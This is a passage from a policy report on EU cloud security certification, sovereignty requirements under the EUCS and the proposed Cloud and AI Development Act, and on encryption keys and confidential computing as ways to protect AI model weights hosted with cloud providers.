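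An alternative to requiring immunity from foreign law is to require disclosure. Under the 2020 draft, customers would have learned where their data was and which law applied, and could then have decided whether to accept those terms. This puts more work on customers, but it lets a company that does not worry about American warrants buy an American service with a high-level certificate. Many German companies may not worry about them. In a 2024 survey by the trade association Bitkom, 97 per cent of respondents attached great importance to a cloud's performance, but just under 60 per cent said the same about its data centres being in Germany or the EU, or about a trustworthy country of origin.

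A label with ownership rules might also steer customers away from the companies with the largest security teams. According to Bômont, Baltic and eastern European states, which are frequent targets of Russian cyberattacks, prioritise the most advanced protection and often buy it from American firms. Propp points out that American providers helped Ukraine move government services quickly to secure clouds. The association of Europe's clearing houses, which guarantee trades on financial markets, feared losing security technology that only non-European providers offer. Rules that keep data and staff in one territory can also make it harder to share information about attacks, and extra data centres give attackers more places to break in.

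This objection deserves weight because a Russian break-in is probably a more pressing danger to a ministry in Tallinn than an American warrant. However, ENISA designed both high levels to resist sophisticated attackers, so a poorly defended European company should not have obtained a CS-EL4 certificate. Customers would have lost whatever protection the hyperscalers offer beyond the required standard. That extra protection matters most to customers, such as owners of frontier weights, who expect a capable state to attack them.

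### One label, its price and trade law

If the EU does not set a common rule, member states will set their own, as France has done with SecNumCloud and Germany with C5. A provider that sells in several countries must then pay for several audits, and competing companies in different countries face different restrictions on which clouds they can use. A single label would spread the cost of compliance over a larger market. It would also discourage "certification shopping", in which a provider applies in the country with the most lenient assessors.

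Opponents answered that a single label with immunity rules would do more harm than good. Customers would have fewer suppliers to choose from, pay higher prices and lose access to some new products, while other countries might retaliate against European providers. Two think tanks, the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE) in Brussels and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, supplied much of the economic argument. ITIF lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its supporters. ECIPE gets its core funding from a Swedish free-enterprise foundation and also accepts project funding from companies. Their funding is a reason to examine their assumptions about how quickly European providers could replace American ones, but not to dismiss their findings. Eckhardt and Hoffmann of cep, a German think tank that belongs to a free-market foundation,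 see security and geopolitical benefits in sovereignty requirements, but also economic disadvantages and legal problems.

The trade objection rests on two World Trade Organization agreements. The Government Procurement Agreement requires members to treat covered foreign suppliers no less favourably than local ones when governments buy services. The General Agreement on Trade in Services contains similar commitments for private markets, including computer services. American trade associations called the draft "almost certainly inconsistent" with these duties, and the American ambassador to the organisation criticised the EUCS at a meeting in June 2023.

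Both agreements have exceptions for national security, privacy and other public interests. Propp suggests that the draft may have referred so often to public order, safety and health because the Commission had these exceptions in mind. The WTO has issued few rulings on cloud services, so it is hard to predict who would win a dispute. The EU would take a legal risk by adopting such rules, but it would not clearly break its commitments.

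Some Europeans defended the draft by comparing it to FedRAMP, the programme under which the American government approves clouds for its own use. Propp rejects the comparison. FedRAMP assesses technical and administrative controls, and has certified foreign providers even at its high level. It restricts where data can be located only at that level, and nearly 80 per cent of approved services are at the moderate level. FedRAMP also applies only to government contracts, whereas member states could extend the EUCS to private companies through NIS2.

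But the United States does exclude suppliers because of their nationality. It bans federal purchases of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and it reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It makes these decisions under separate laws and leaves them out of the security certificate.

### The two camps and how they shifted

Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed the July 2022 paper against the sovereignty requirements. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU also opposed them and complained that ENISA was drafting the scheme without enough transparency. American trade groups asked their government to raise the matter with the EU at ministerial level.

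France led the supporters of the immunity requirements. Bômont lists Italy, Spain and Germany as its allies, but Propp reports that Germany kept an "ambiguous silence" when the working group discussed the draft in May 2023, so German support was probably weaker than France's. Many European cloud providers signed an open letter urging ENISA not to give in to pressure, and large European industrial companies condemned the removal of the requirements in 2024.

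Commercial interests help explain the division. The Netherlands and Poland had agreements with American hyperscalers, while French companies had spent heavily to meet SecNumCloud's requirements. European providers that expected to gain customers from the rule had as direct an interest in its adoption as Amazon had in its defeat.

Donald Trump's return to office led some opponents of the immunity requirement to reconsider their reliance on American providers. In June 2025 Denmark, then in a dispute with Trump over Greenland, announced that it would start moving government systems from Microsoft to open-source software. Members of the Dutch parliament proposed that Dutch or European clouds should host at least 30 per cent of government systems. These steps concerned government purchasing and did not mean that either country accepted immunity as a condition for a security certificate. Meanwhile,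 France and its allies were finding that sovereignty rules did little to weaken the hyperscalers' dominance of the market, because the hyperscalers' new regional clouds were also winning customers who wanted a "sovereign" service.

Supporters kept pushing for the requirements after they were dropped. In February 2025 the French far-right MEP Sarah Knafo submitted a draft report arguing that the EUCS should offer guarantees like those of the French scheme, according to Euronews (2025). Eurosmart, a digital security industry association, argued in *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification* (2025) that the Cybersecurity Act needed to change to allow a "High+" level.

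### The 2026 revision of the Cybersecurity Act

The Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act on 20 January 2026. A few months earlier, it had been considering whether to bring "non-technical risk factors" into certification, which would have given Annex J a firmer legal basis. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) instead focuses certification on technical risks and deals with foreign interference in a separate framework for technology supply chains. Clifford Chance interprets this in *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) as ruling out any sovereignty requirement in a certificate. The Commission acknowledges that the EU took nearly five years to adopt its first certification scheme, and attributes the delays partly to debates about data sovereignty.

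The supply-chain framework is too broad for the problem that Annex J addressed. The Commission or at least three member states can request a risk assessment, which must normally be completed within six months. If the Commission finds that a country poses "serious and structural" non-technical risks, it can designate that country, and companies established in or controlled from it then face restrictions. Mobile operators would have up to 36 months to remove key components from high-risk suppliers. The EU could use these powers against a Chinese equipment maker, but it could hardly designate the United States over the CLOUD Act, because that would restrict the companies that run most of the EU's cloud services.

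The Commission relies on the Cloud and AI Development Act to address that problem. The act brings back graded sovereignty criteria as rules for public procurement. The Commission says in its *Cybersecurity package questions answers* that the two laws will fill the gaps on sovereignty and that work on the EUCS will resume. This resembles the American division between a technical certificate for everyone and separate rules about whom to trust.

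Several business groups approve of the separation. Konfederacja Lewiatan's *Uzupelnienie stanowiska Konfederacji Lewiatan w sprawie aktu o cyberbezpieczenstwie* (2026), a paper from a Polish employers' organisation, strongly welcomes limiting certification to technical risks. The EESC's *Cybersecurity Act*, a summary of an expert hearing at the EU's Economic and Social Committee, makes a similar recommendation. The supply-chain rules are less popular. DIGITALEUROPE's *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), from a technology trade association, supports their aim but warns that they could lead to far-reaching measures without a clear enough procedure.

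France and the Netherlands, which led the opposing camps in 2023, have both asked for clarity on how the new Cybersecurity Act will fit with the Cloud and AI Development Act, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Mechanism for excluding high risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. They now share an interest in settling the immunity question outside the certificate.

The proposal could still reopen part of the old dispute. A scheme may contain "extension profiles", sets of extra requirements for particular uses. Companies could use them, among other things, to show that they meet stricter national cybersecurity rules. France might argue that its rules on foreign law belong in such a profile, and its opponents would reply that the framework covers only technical risks. The restriction to technical risks could also threaten the disclosure duties that survived in the 2024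 draft, since the law that applies to a provider is not a technical matter.

Progress on the law has been slow. Twenty member states sent written comments on the certification rules, according to a May progress report from the Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Member states generally welcomed voluntary certification, but they questioned some of the deadlines and wanted a larger role in developing schemes. *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says* (Tar, 2026) reports that in August the Parliament's lead negotiator, the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová, was still setting out priorities for the law. Once the law is in force, ENISA will have 12 months from a Commission request to deliver a draft scheme, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to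 the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). The member states would still have to accept that draft.

### The same choice in a standard for model weights

Anyone who writes a security standard for hosting model weights will have to decide how to handle jurisdiction. If the standard covers only technical controls, a government may still be able to order a certified provider to copy the weights, and the developer could not learn of that risk from the certificate. But governments may argue for years over a requirement for immunity from foreign law. When the Commission requested the EUCS in December 2019, OpenAI's most capable released model was GPT-2. If a standard for model weights takes as long to agree, several generations of models could be released before it is ready.

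Immunity from foreign law also depends on the customer's home country. American law is foreign to a French ministry, but for an American developer that rents machines in Paris, the foreign law is French, and S3NS offers no protection from it. The EU could define "foreign" as anything outside the Union. An international standard for model weights would have no such common definition, so it could not certify a provider as immune for all customers.

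It could instead require disclosure, as ENISA did in 2020, but in more detail. A provider would list the countries where it, its owners and its affiliates do business, the places where its administrators work, and the shareholders who can direct it. An auditor can check each of these facts without predicting what a foreign judge would do. The developer would then decide which governments it would accept within reach of its weights, and its contract could require advance notice of any change. The developer still would not know whether one of those governments had already served a secret order.

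## The four assurance levels of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

After the EU failed to agree on a single certificate of immunity from foreign law, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026. The act would instead sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" according to how far they keep foreign owners and governments away from the customer's data and systems. Public bodies would have to buy services at the level suited to the work involved.

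Higher levels require less trust in the provider. Keeping a provider outside the trust boundary costs money and narrows the choice of services, so a customer should do it only as far as the possible harm justifies. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary public water company, which could run its payroll, helpdesk and stock management on a level 1 cloud because a leak or outage there would do limited damage. The systems that monitor the water and warn of incidents might need level 2, 3 or 4.

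CADA partly addresses the objection by ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, that a good average score can hide complete exposure to foreign law. A provider must meet every criterion for its level and the levels below, so strength in one area cannot make up for failure in another.

### What each level requires

The criteria are in Annex II of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). These are the main differences between the levels:

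| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed if the provider prevents foreign access, disruption and sanctions | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Barred |
| Staff | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Foreign software | No specific limit | Allowed with source code audits and a migration plan | Allowed with source code audits and a migration plan | No foreign control over its development |
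| EU cybersecurity certificate, once one exists | Not required | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |
| Who checks first | The provider | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |

Level 1 is mainly a residency promise. The provider must have a company in the EU and keep its infrastructure and customer data there, including telemetry (the usage data a service collects as it runs). The public body can agree to exceptions.

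One level 1 criterion goes beyond residency, and it is the most relevant part of the level for an owner of model weights because it addresses theft. A provider under foreign control must guarantee, with evidence from independent sources, that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. A government that learns of an unpatched flaw can use it to break into the cloud without serving an order on anyone. China has such a reporting rule, and Propp thinks American law on cyber incidents may also conflict with the criterion. The Commission apparently disagrees, since it expects the American hyperscalers to qualify for level 1.

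Level 2 allows a provider to have a foreign owner but tries to prevent the owner from misusing its control. The provider must take legal, technical and organisational measures that prevent the owner or its government from reading customer data, disrupting or degrading the service, or depriving it of staff and equipment. The owner must also be unable to make the provider enforce foreign sanctions, unless these are legitimate under EU or national law. If the software comes from a foreign company, the provider must block any remote feature that could tamper with the system, including during updates. CADA is therefore more explicit than most European arrangements about the provider's power to alter the system.

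From level 2 upwards, European companies with business abroad must also keep their foreign subsidiaries legally, technically and organisationally separate. For example, a subsidiary must have no administrator accounts in the European systems. That would stop OVHcloud's Canadian staff from fetching files stored in France. But it might not have satisfied the Ontario judge, who treated OVHcloud itself as present in Canada.

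At level 3, no foreign state or company may control the provider or the subcontractors involved in the service. CADA borrows its definition of control from the EU's defence fund, where it means the ability to exercise decisive influence, directly or through other companies. The Commission can make an exception for an "associated" country, whose companies could then apply for level 3. According to the European Commission's text, such a country must meet six conditions:

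- The EU has recognised its protection of personal data as adequate.
- Its powers over providers do not conflict with the Data Act's rules on government access to non-personal data.
- It cannot compel a provider to disrupt a service or enforce sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
- It does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its market is open to European clouds.
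- It gives European providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States has an adequacy decision, but it covers only companies certified under the Data Privacy Framework. Propp still expects the third condition, on disruption and sanctions, to be an obstacle, and American export controls on advanced technology would be hard to reconcile with the fourth. Britain, Japan and Switzerland are plausible candidates because the Commission discussed the act with them while preparing it. But they have their own sanctions laws, so a strict reading of the third condition could exclude them too.

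Level 4 also requires that no foreign state or company have effective control over how a software component is designed, developed and maintained. Such control includes the ability to influence which security holes are repaired first. A European company running an American product under licence cannot meet this test, however carefully it inspects the updates. Open-source software has a better chance, because a European provider can maintain its own version if the project's foreign leaders take it in an unwelcome direction.

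### How much work would fall under each level

In its impact assessment, the European Commission estimates that 70 per cent of public-sector use cases need only level 1, 20 per cent level 2, 9 per cent level 3 and 1 per cent level 4. Propp reports these figures as shares of contracts, but one contract can cover many use cases.

The estimate is rough. It draws on discussions with three public authorities that represent about 200 contracting bodies, out of some 6,400 public entities in highly critical sectors, and on an inference from SecNumCloud. The Commission took 10 per cent of use cases to need more than SecNumCloud offers, and assumed that the French standard was meant for a fifth to a quarter of the rest. That gives 18 to 22.5 per cent, hence the 20 per cent for level 2. The calculation treats SecNumCloud as roughly equivalent to level 2, although its limits on foreign ownership look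 more like level 3. If governments equate SecNumCloud with level 3 instead, more of their work will end up at that level.

The shares also matter commercially. According to Propp, OVHcloud estimates that it needs 15 per cent of Europe's public procurement closed to foreign competition to reach a competitive size. Levels 3 and 4 together account for 10 per cent of use cases, but nobody has published how much those use cases would be worth.

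Within a year of the act's entry into force, each member state would have to identify the public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, defence and policing, and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would use level 1. The Commission could overrule a member state's choice if it considered it inadequate. If an activity had to change clouds, the move could take no more than 12 months.

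A public body could still buy an unrecognised service in exceptional cases, for example if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Propp thinks these exceptions could let the hyperscalers back into public contracts, and cites the Health Data Hub's years with Microsoft as an example.

### What an auditor would examine

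At level 1, the provider assesses itself and publishes a statement of conformity. The authority in its home member state checks the statement unless the provider is a small or medium-sized company. For the higher levels, the provider hires and pays an auditor. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold the provider related non-audit services in the previous year. The home authority then reviews the evidence, and other member states have 60 days to object. The Commission settles any remaining disputes. An auditor must review the result every year.

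Annex III lists the evidence an auditor should request. Much of it concerns facts that documents can prove:

- For ownership, the auditor traces every holder of at least 5 per cent of the capital or votes up to the ultimate owner, and reads shareholder agreements, loan contracts and board minutes.
- For location, the auditor checks the street address of each site, including backup sites, and the payroll records and timesheets of the staff.
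- For support, the auditor looks for network controls that block remote administration from outside the EU.
- For software, the provider supplies a complete list of components with their countries of origin, and a tested plan for switching to alternatives.

The auditor must also have access to the source code of foreign software. This could take CADA further than SecNumCloud, whose audits do not appear to cover suppliers' code. But access may not lead to a full review, because reviewing a hyperscaler's whole platform would be an enormous task and the criteria require code audits only for "security-relevant" components.

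Providers must report changes that could affect their recognition, such as a sale, to the auditor and the home authority "as soon as possible". The act does not require them to tell customers at the same time, so customers get less direct warning than under SecNumCloud. Customers could watch the Commission's public register, which would show a withdrawn recognition but not the events that led to it.

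### Whether an American-owned provider could pass level 2

Level 2 depends on proving that a foreign owner's power will have no effect, which is harder to document than ownership. Annex II requires the provider to show that its measures "prevent" foreign access and disruption. Annex III sets a much harder test for providers under foreign control, in which the auditor should ask for evidence that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request.

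The legal part is the most difficult. European law can forbid a subsidiary to cooperate with an order under the CLOUD Act, but the American parent must still obey the order. This creates conflicting legal obligations, which is different from making the company legally unable to comply. The EU has already put similar prohibitions in its blocking statute against foreign sanctions and in the Data Act, and Propp judges that neither has been notably effective.

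It is easier to make a provider technically unable to read data than to exercise the other powers, because the customer can withhold the keys. But Annex III covers requests for customer data "including encrypted data", and a company that runs the storage can usually copy an encrypted file. AWS's argument that it can surrender only data it has technical access to is therefore a weaker defence here than against an ordinary warrant. Anyone who runs a machine can also switch it off, so if "unable" meant that nobody at the provider could disrupt the service, a European company would fail the test too. The test makes sense only if "unable" means that the foreign owner cannot bring about the disclosure or the shutdown against the will of the European staff.

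That leaves operational inability, which depends on employees in Europe refusing an instruction. They could plausibly refuse, but the owner can normally replace the managers who employ them. An auditor could check that no administrator account exists in Seattle, but not how a director in Germany would behave while an American court was fining the parent company every day.

Annex III also requires a record of every foreign request and evidence that the customer will learn of each one. American law can forbid providers from disclosing such requests, so an auditor who found an empty record would not know whether the provider had received no requests or had kept one secret.

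A strict reading of the evidence requirements would therefore keep a wholly American-owned provider out of level 2. But Annex III is only indicative, and the Commission expects in its impact assessment that some non-European companies will qualify if they can demonstrate the absence of foreign interference, though it does not explain how they could do so. The outcome would depend on how demanding the auditor and the home authority were, and providers would choose their own auditors.

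### Where AWS and S3NS might fall

Nobody has assessed any service against the four levels, so we can only infer where existing clouds would fall. In the act's recitals, the European Commission states that the hyperscalers' tailored sovereign offers do not address the core problems of foreign law and disruption.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud would probably qualify for level 1, though AWS would have to show that the routine information leaving through its transfer gateway contains no customer telemetry. Level 2 would be harder. It requires support to begin and end in the EU, but an AWS engineer has described guiding repairs from the United States through European colleagues. It also requires outside auditors to have access to source code, which AWS has so far promised only to its own European staff. Amazon could change both practices, but no contract could exempt it from American law,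 and its own terms leave room for disclosure under an American order. The service could not qualify for level 3 without a Commission decision in favour of the United States.

S3NS has a much stronger case for level 2, because Thales owns the operator and Google's staff do not run the service. Whether it could qualify for level 3 is uncertain, partly because the Commission's documents give different indications of where joint ventures belong. The impact assessment uses "sovereign joint ventures" with hyperscalers as its main example of level 2. But a note in Annex III, beside a level 3 item about foreign software, states that joint ventures between European and foreign companies can qualify for "this level".

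The result for S3NS may depend on whether an auditor thinks Google controls it. Under Annex III, a very long-term supply agreement combined with structural links can amount to control. Google supplies the whole platform, and Thales has described S3NS as a joint venture with Google. ANSSI's finding that the service offers protection from non-EU law would help S3NS argue that Google has no decisive influence. S3NS cannot reach Level 4 while Google decides how the software develops.

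### The scoring system the Commission tried first

Before proposing CADA, the Commission used a different method for its own purchases. Under its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, it assessed bidders on eight objectives, including legal exposure, operations, supply chain, technology and environmental sustainability. Each bidder received a level from 0 to 4 on each objective and had to reach a minimum on all eight. The Commission then combined the results into a weighted score, in which supply chain counted for 20 per cent, legal and jurisdictional exposure for 10 and environmental sustainability for 5.

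Critics objected that a bidder could offset exposure to foreign law with good marks elsewhere. A bidder that earned only half the marks for legal exposure would lose five points, but could regain them by raising its environmental score from zero to full marks. CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, was among those who objected to averaging such different criteria. The minimum levels limited the problem, since a bidder with very poor legal protection would have been eliminated before scoring, but the objection was sound for bidders above the minimum. CADA prevents this offsetting by making its criteria cumulative.

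The Commission applied the framework to a tender for up to €180 million of cloud services and chose four winners in April 2026. They were STACKIT, owned by the German retail group Schwarz; Scaleway; the Luxembourg company Post Telecom, with OVHcloud and Clever Cloud; and the Belgian company Proximus, with partners including S3NS. All four lead bidders are European, but the Proximus bid relied partly on Google's technology. The Commission therefore accepted a European operator of American software as sovereign enough for at least some of its own work. The Commission also cites the tender as evidence that buyers can apply graded definitions of sovereignty, though the tender tested a scoring method that CADA does not use.

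### Hardware and private customers

Two exclusions limit how well the levels could protect model weights. First, Annex II leaves hardware out of the criteria, so a level 4 cloud, with European owners, staff and software, could run entirely on American processors. The Commission relies on its proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act to deal with risky equipment. It also had a practical reason for the exclusion, since no European company makes a substitute for the leading AI chips and no cloud could qualify for a level that required one.

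Leaving hardware out matters more for weights than for a ministry's archive, because a flaw or hidden function in the chip could expose weights in use, whatever the provider's nationality. The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. EU law defines software as computer code, which includes firmware, and under Annex III auditors check how the provider handles firmware updates. On a strict reading, level 4 would rule out any chip whose American maker controls its firmware, which would defeat the purpose of the exclusion.

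CADA's purchasing duties also exclude some customers. They apply to public bodies, whatever the value of the contract. According to *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, they do not cover public undertakings in the utilities sector. The water company in the Commission's example might therefore be exempt.

Private companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking may carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later require them to do so and to reduce the risks they find. AI developers are not on the list of critical sectors. A developer could still choose a recognised cloud, but would have to read the audit carefully, because Annex III defines a "customer" as a public sector body. If a ministry uploaded a model to run it, the weights would count as customer data, so the auditor would check who could access them.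 A private developer's weights on the same machines would not count as customer data, so the developer would need a contract that extended the same protections to its own files.

### Criticism from both directions

Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the act is too weak and is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up an open European alternative. They object that the public-order test excludes about 70 per cent of public activities from any risk assessment, and that level 2 allows sovereign clouds involving American hyperscalers. They also want the hardware exclusion removed and a public consultation held before the Commission approves any associated country.

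The text gives some support to their warning that the framework could become a ceiling. The Commission's explanatory memorandum describes level 1 as a minimum, but under the relevant article, bodies outside the public-order category "shall use" level 1 services. A town council that required level 3 might face a complaint from an excluded bidder. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding "at least".

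Warso and Irion found another gap, in the limits on AI training. From level 2 upwards, nobody may use data generated by the use of a service to train an AI system that a foreign company operates. The ban does not explicitly cover everything a customer uploads or stop a provider from training its own models on customer data inside the EU. Warso and Irion propose requiring the public body's permission for any such training.

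They also distrust the Commission's power to settle disputes between national authorities and decide which foreign countries qualify for level 3, because it would expose the Commission to geopolitical pressure. They would have an independent board of national authorities keep national decisions consistent. The concern is serious because the US government could make recognition of American providers part of a trade negotiation.

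Foreign companies make the opposite complaint. Technology associations from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have urged member states to make the act non-discriminatory, proportionate and open to trade partners. Propp reports that American cloud providers have also privately raised concerns with the US Commerce Department, which has begun talking to its European counterparts. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that several EU organisations support the proposal, while most critics who consider it discriminatory are from outside the EU. Bitkom's *Cloud AI Development Act*, a German digital industry position paper, welcomes the framework but calls for verifiable criteria and openness to trusted partners.

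Which complaint proves right depends largely on how auditors treat American-owned providers at level 2. If auditors accept them, the act closes about 10 per cent of public use cases to these providers, and Warso and Irion's prediction looks sound. If auditors apply Annex III strictly, the act closes about 30 per cent, including most of the work that governments consider critical.

The Parliament and the Council were still working on the proposal in November 2026. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the sovereignty framework will be one of the main points of dispute between them. The law firm Jones Day's advice to software companies, *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), says the core of the framework is highly likely to survive. The institutions have agreed to aim for a deal by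 the end of 2027, and the Commission assumes that the act will take effect in early 2029. After that, the Commission would have to review the criteria at least every 18 months. It could amend them itself unless the Parliament or the Council objected, so a provider that passed level 2 in 2029 could face a different test two years later.

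## Encryption keys and confidential computing

Customers can do little about a cloud provider's legal position or staff, but they can often make the provider technically unable to disclose their data, which auditors would look for under the Cloud and AI Development Act. Such a provider cannot read the data even when ordered to, because it lacks the keys or the access.

Immunity from foreign law makes a foreign order for data unlawful or unenforceable, but the provider may still be able to read everything it stores, and so may a thief on its staff. A provider without the encryption keys holds only ciphertext, the scrambled output of encryption, so neither a court in any country nor a thief can get readable data from it. Being technically unable to read the data is therefore more valuable than legal immunity for protecting model weights. However, this protection covers only reading, and the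 provider may be able to end it by altering its systems.

### One file under three key arrangements

Suppose a developer stores an encrypted weights file with a cloud provider and later runs the model there. Clouds normally use two layers of keys. The storage service encrypts the file with a data key, and a separate key service encrypts that data key with a root key. The storage service keeps the encrypted data key beside the file. To open the file, it sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which decrypts and returns it. Whoever controls the root key therefore controls access to the weights until they are decrypted.

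With provider-managed keys, the provider holds the root key and decides when to use it. With customer-managed keys, the customer sets the rules for using the root key, can disable it and can see a log of its use, but the key normally stays in the provider's key service. AWS says it cannot access these keys, which is a claim about how it built that service. With external key management, the root key is in a system the provider does not run, on the customer's premises or at another company, and the provider must send that system a request whenever it needs the key. AWS and Google both offer external key management.

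| Stage | Provider-managed key | Customer-managed key | External key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | The provider can decrypt the file whenever it likes | The provider's hardware holds the root key and applies the customer's rules | The provider has only ciphertext until the customer's system grants a request |
| Transfer within the cloud | The provider's systems open the file and hold the keys for the connection | The same, once the customer's rules allow it | The same, once the customer's system has granted the request |
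| Use | The weights are readable in the machine's memory | The same | The same |

During transfer, the storage service decrypts the file and sends it to the rented machine over an encrypted connection. The provider's systems hold the connection's temporary keys at one or both ends, so this encryption protects the file from someone tapping the cable but not from the provider. The developer can avoid the problem by encrypting the file before uploading it. The provider then handles only ciphertext until the file reaches the rented machine.

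Neither precaution helps once the model is running, because the provider's hypervisor can read the weights in an ordinary machine's memory, wherever the root key is kept. For the same reason, the European Data Protection Board found no adequate technical measure for cases where the provider needs unencrypted data.

### What refusing a key request achieves

If a court orders the provider to produce the stored file, the provider needs the external root key to decrypt it. The customer can refuse the provider's request to use the key, and the authority must then approach the customer directly. The request is also recorded in a log that the customer controls, even if the court has forbidden the provider to mention the order.

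The trace may be hard to recognise because a request made under an order can look like thousands of routine ones. Google can attach a reason to each request, such as the customer's own use or a third party's demand for data, and the customer can refuse requests by category. But Google supplies the reason, so the customer has to trust it to label requests honestly, including those it would have the most incentive to disguise.

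A refusal also affects only future decryption. When a customer attaches an encrypted virtual disk to a machine at AWS, for example, the server's hardware keeps the disk's data key until the customer detaches the disk. A model server might run for weeks after a single decryption request. If the developer then refuses further requests, the server cannot reload the weights after a restart, but the copy in its memory remains. To remove that copy, the developer must shut down the machine through the provider's control plane.

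External keys reduce reliability. If the customer's key system fails, the customer's machines may be unable to restart or open files until it recovers. A weights owner may accept this risk more readily than a hospital would.

### Confidential computing step by step

Confidential computing tries to extend technical inability to data in use. The processor sets aside protected memory for one virtual machine and keeps the provider's hypervisor out of it. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. Intel's version for virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a server that combines TDX with eight of NVIDIA's B200 accelerators, which have a confidential mode of their own. A developer could load weights onto such a server as follows:

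1. The processor creates a memory key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. It encrypts everything the virtual machine keeps in its private part of main memory.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor measures the software it loads, which means computing a short fingerprint of it. Any change to that software produces a different fingerprint.
3. The developer's key system, which runs outside the provider's cloud, sends the virtual machine a random number. The processor returns a signed statement that contains the number, the fingerprint and the version of the processor's own firmware. This is attestation, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.
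4. The GPUs start in confidential mode and produce signed statements about their own state.
5. The key system checks that the signatures lead back to Intel and NVIDIA, and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved. Only then does it release the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can use it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.

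The encrypted links matter because a large model usually needs several GPUs, and its weights, commands and intermediate results travel between the main processor and the GPUs, and from one GPU to another, over wiring in a building the provider controls. The B200 server encrypts these connections. NVIDIA's previous generation, the H100, protected the memory inside the GPU with access controls instead of encryption. NVIDIA reasoned that a probe is much harder to attach there because the memory is in the same sealed package as the GPU's processor.

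Conditional release makes external key management much more useful because the developer's system can withhold the key from any machine that fails the check, rather than rely on a reason supplied by the provider. The check also limits the provider's power to alter systems, which local operation and local ownership hardly do. If someone changes the measured software, the fingerprint no longer matches and the system does not release the key. The fingerprint excludes the hypervisor, because the design assumes it may be hostile. In principle the provider can update the hypervisor every day without putting the weights at risk, so nobody needs to inspect thousands of updates as S3NS does.

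A matching fingerprint shows which software is running but can't establish that it is safe. A program with a flaw that leaks the weights will still pass attestation if the developer has approved it.

Attestation also does not establish where the machine is. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker can divert the connection so that a client checks a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The weakness affects products including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. A key system built on the same protocol could send the key that decrypts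 a model's weights to the wrong machine.

### The cost in speed

Few companies would use confidential computing if it halved a model's output. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured its effect on output by running the same models on the same server with the protection on and then off.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Model with 229 billion parameters on four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% less output |
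| The same model on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% less output |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% less output |
| Model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| Model with 72 billion parameters on one GPU, modified software | Usually under 1% less output |
| Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight GPUs | 11–13% more time per step |

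In confidential mode, the GPUs calculate almost as fast as usual, and nearly all the delay comes from communication. Each command from the main processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up when the software sends some 180 commands for every step in producing an answer. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. Standard software also makes the GPU wait for results to be copied back in confidential mode, which accounts for the worst figures in the table. Better software cannot remove the delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which is why training slows down more than well-configured hosting. Training with a more compact 8-bit number format took 24 per cent longer in confidential mode.

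Confidential mode slows older hardware more. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a single H100 rented from Google's cloud. Under a steady load, confidential mode reduced total output by about 15 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17.5 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one. The wait for the first word of an answer grew by 22 and 28 per cent respectively. The paper recommends 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity as a starting point.

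So speed is no longer a good reason to leave confidential mode off for a model that fits on one recent server. The evidence is thinner for the largest models, which developers spread over many servers. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server. They note that confidential mode blocks the direct route that GPUs in different servers normally use to exchange data, so the data must pass through the main processors instead. They did not measure the resulting slowdown. Neither study tested whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a safeguard against tampered start-up software, turned off.

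### Nitro and trust in the builder

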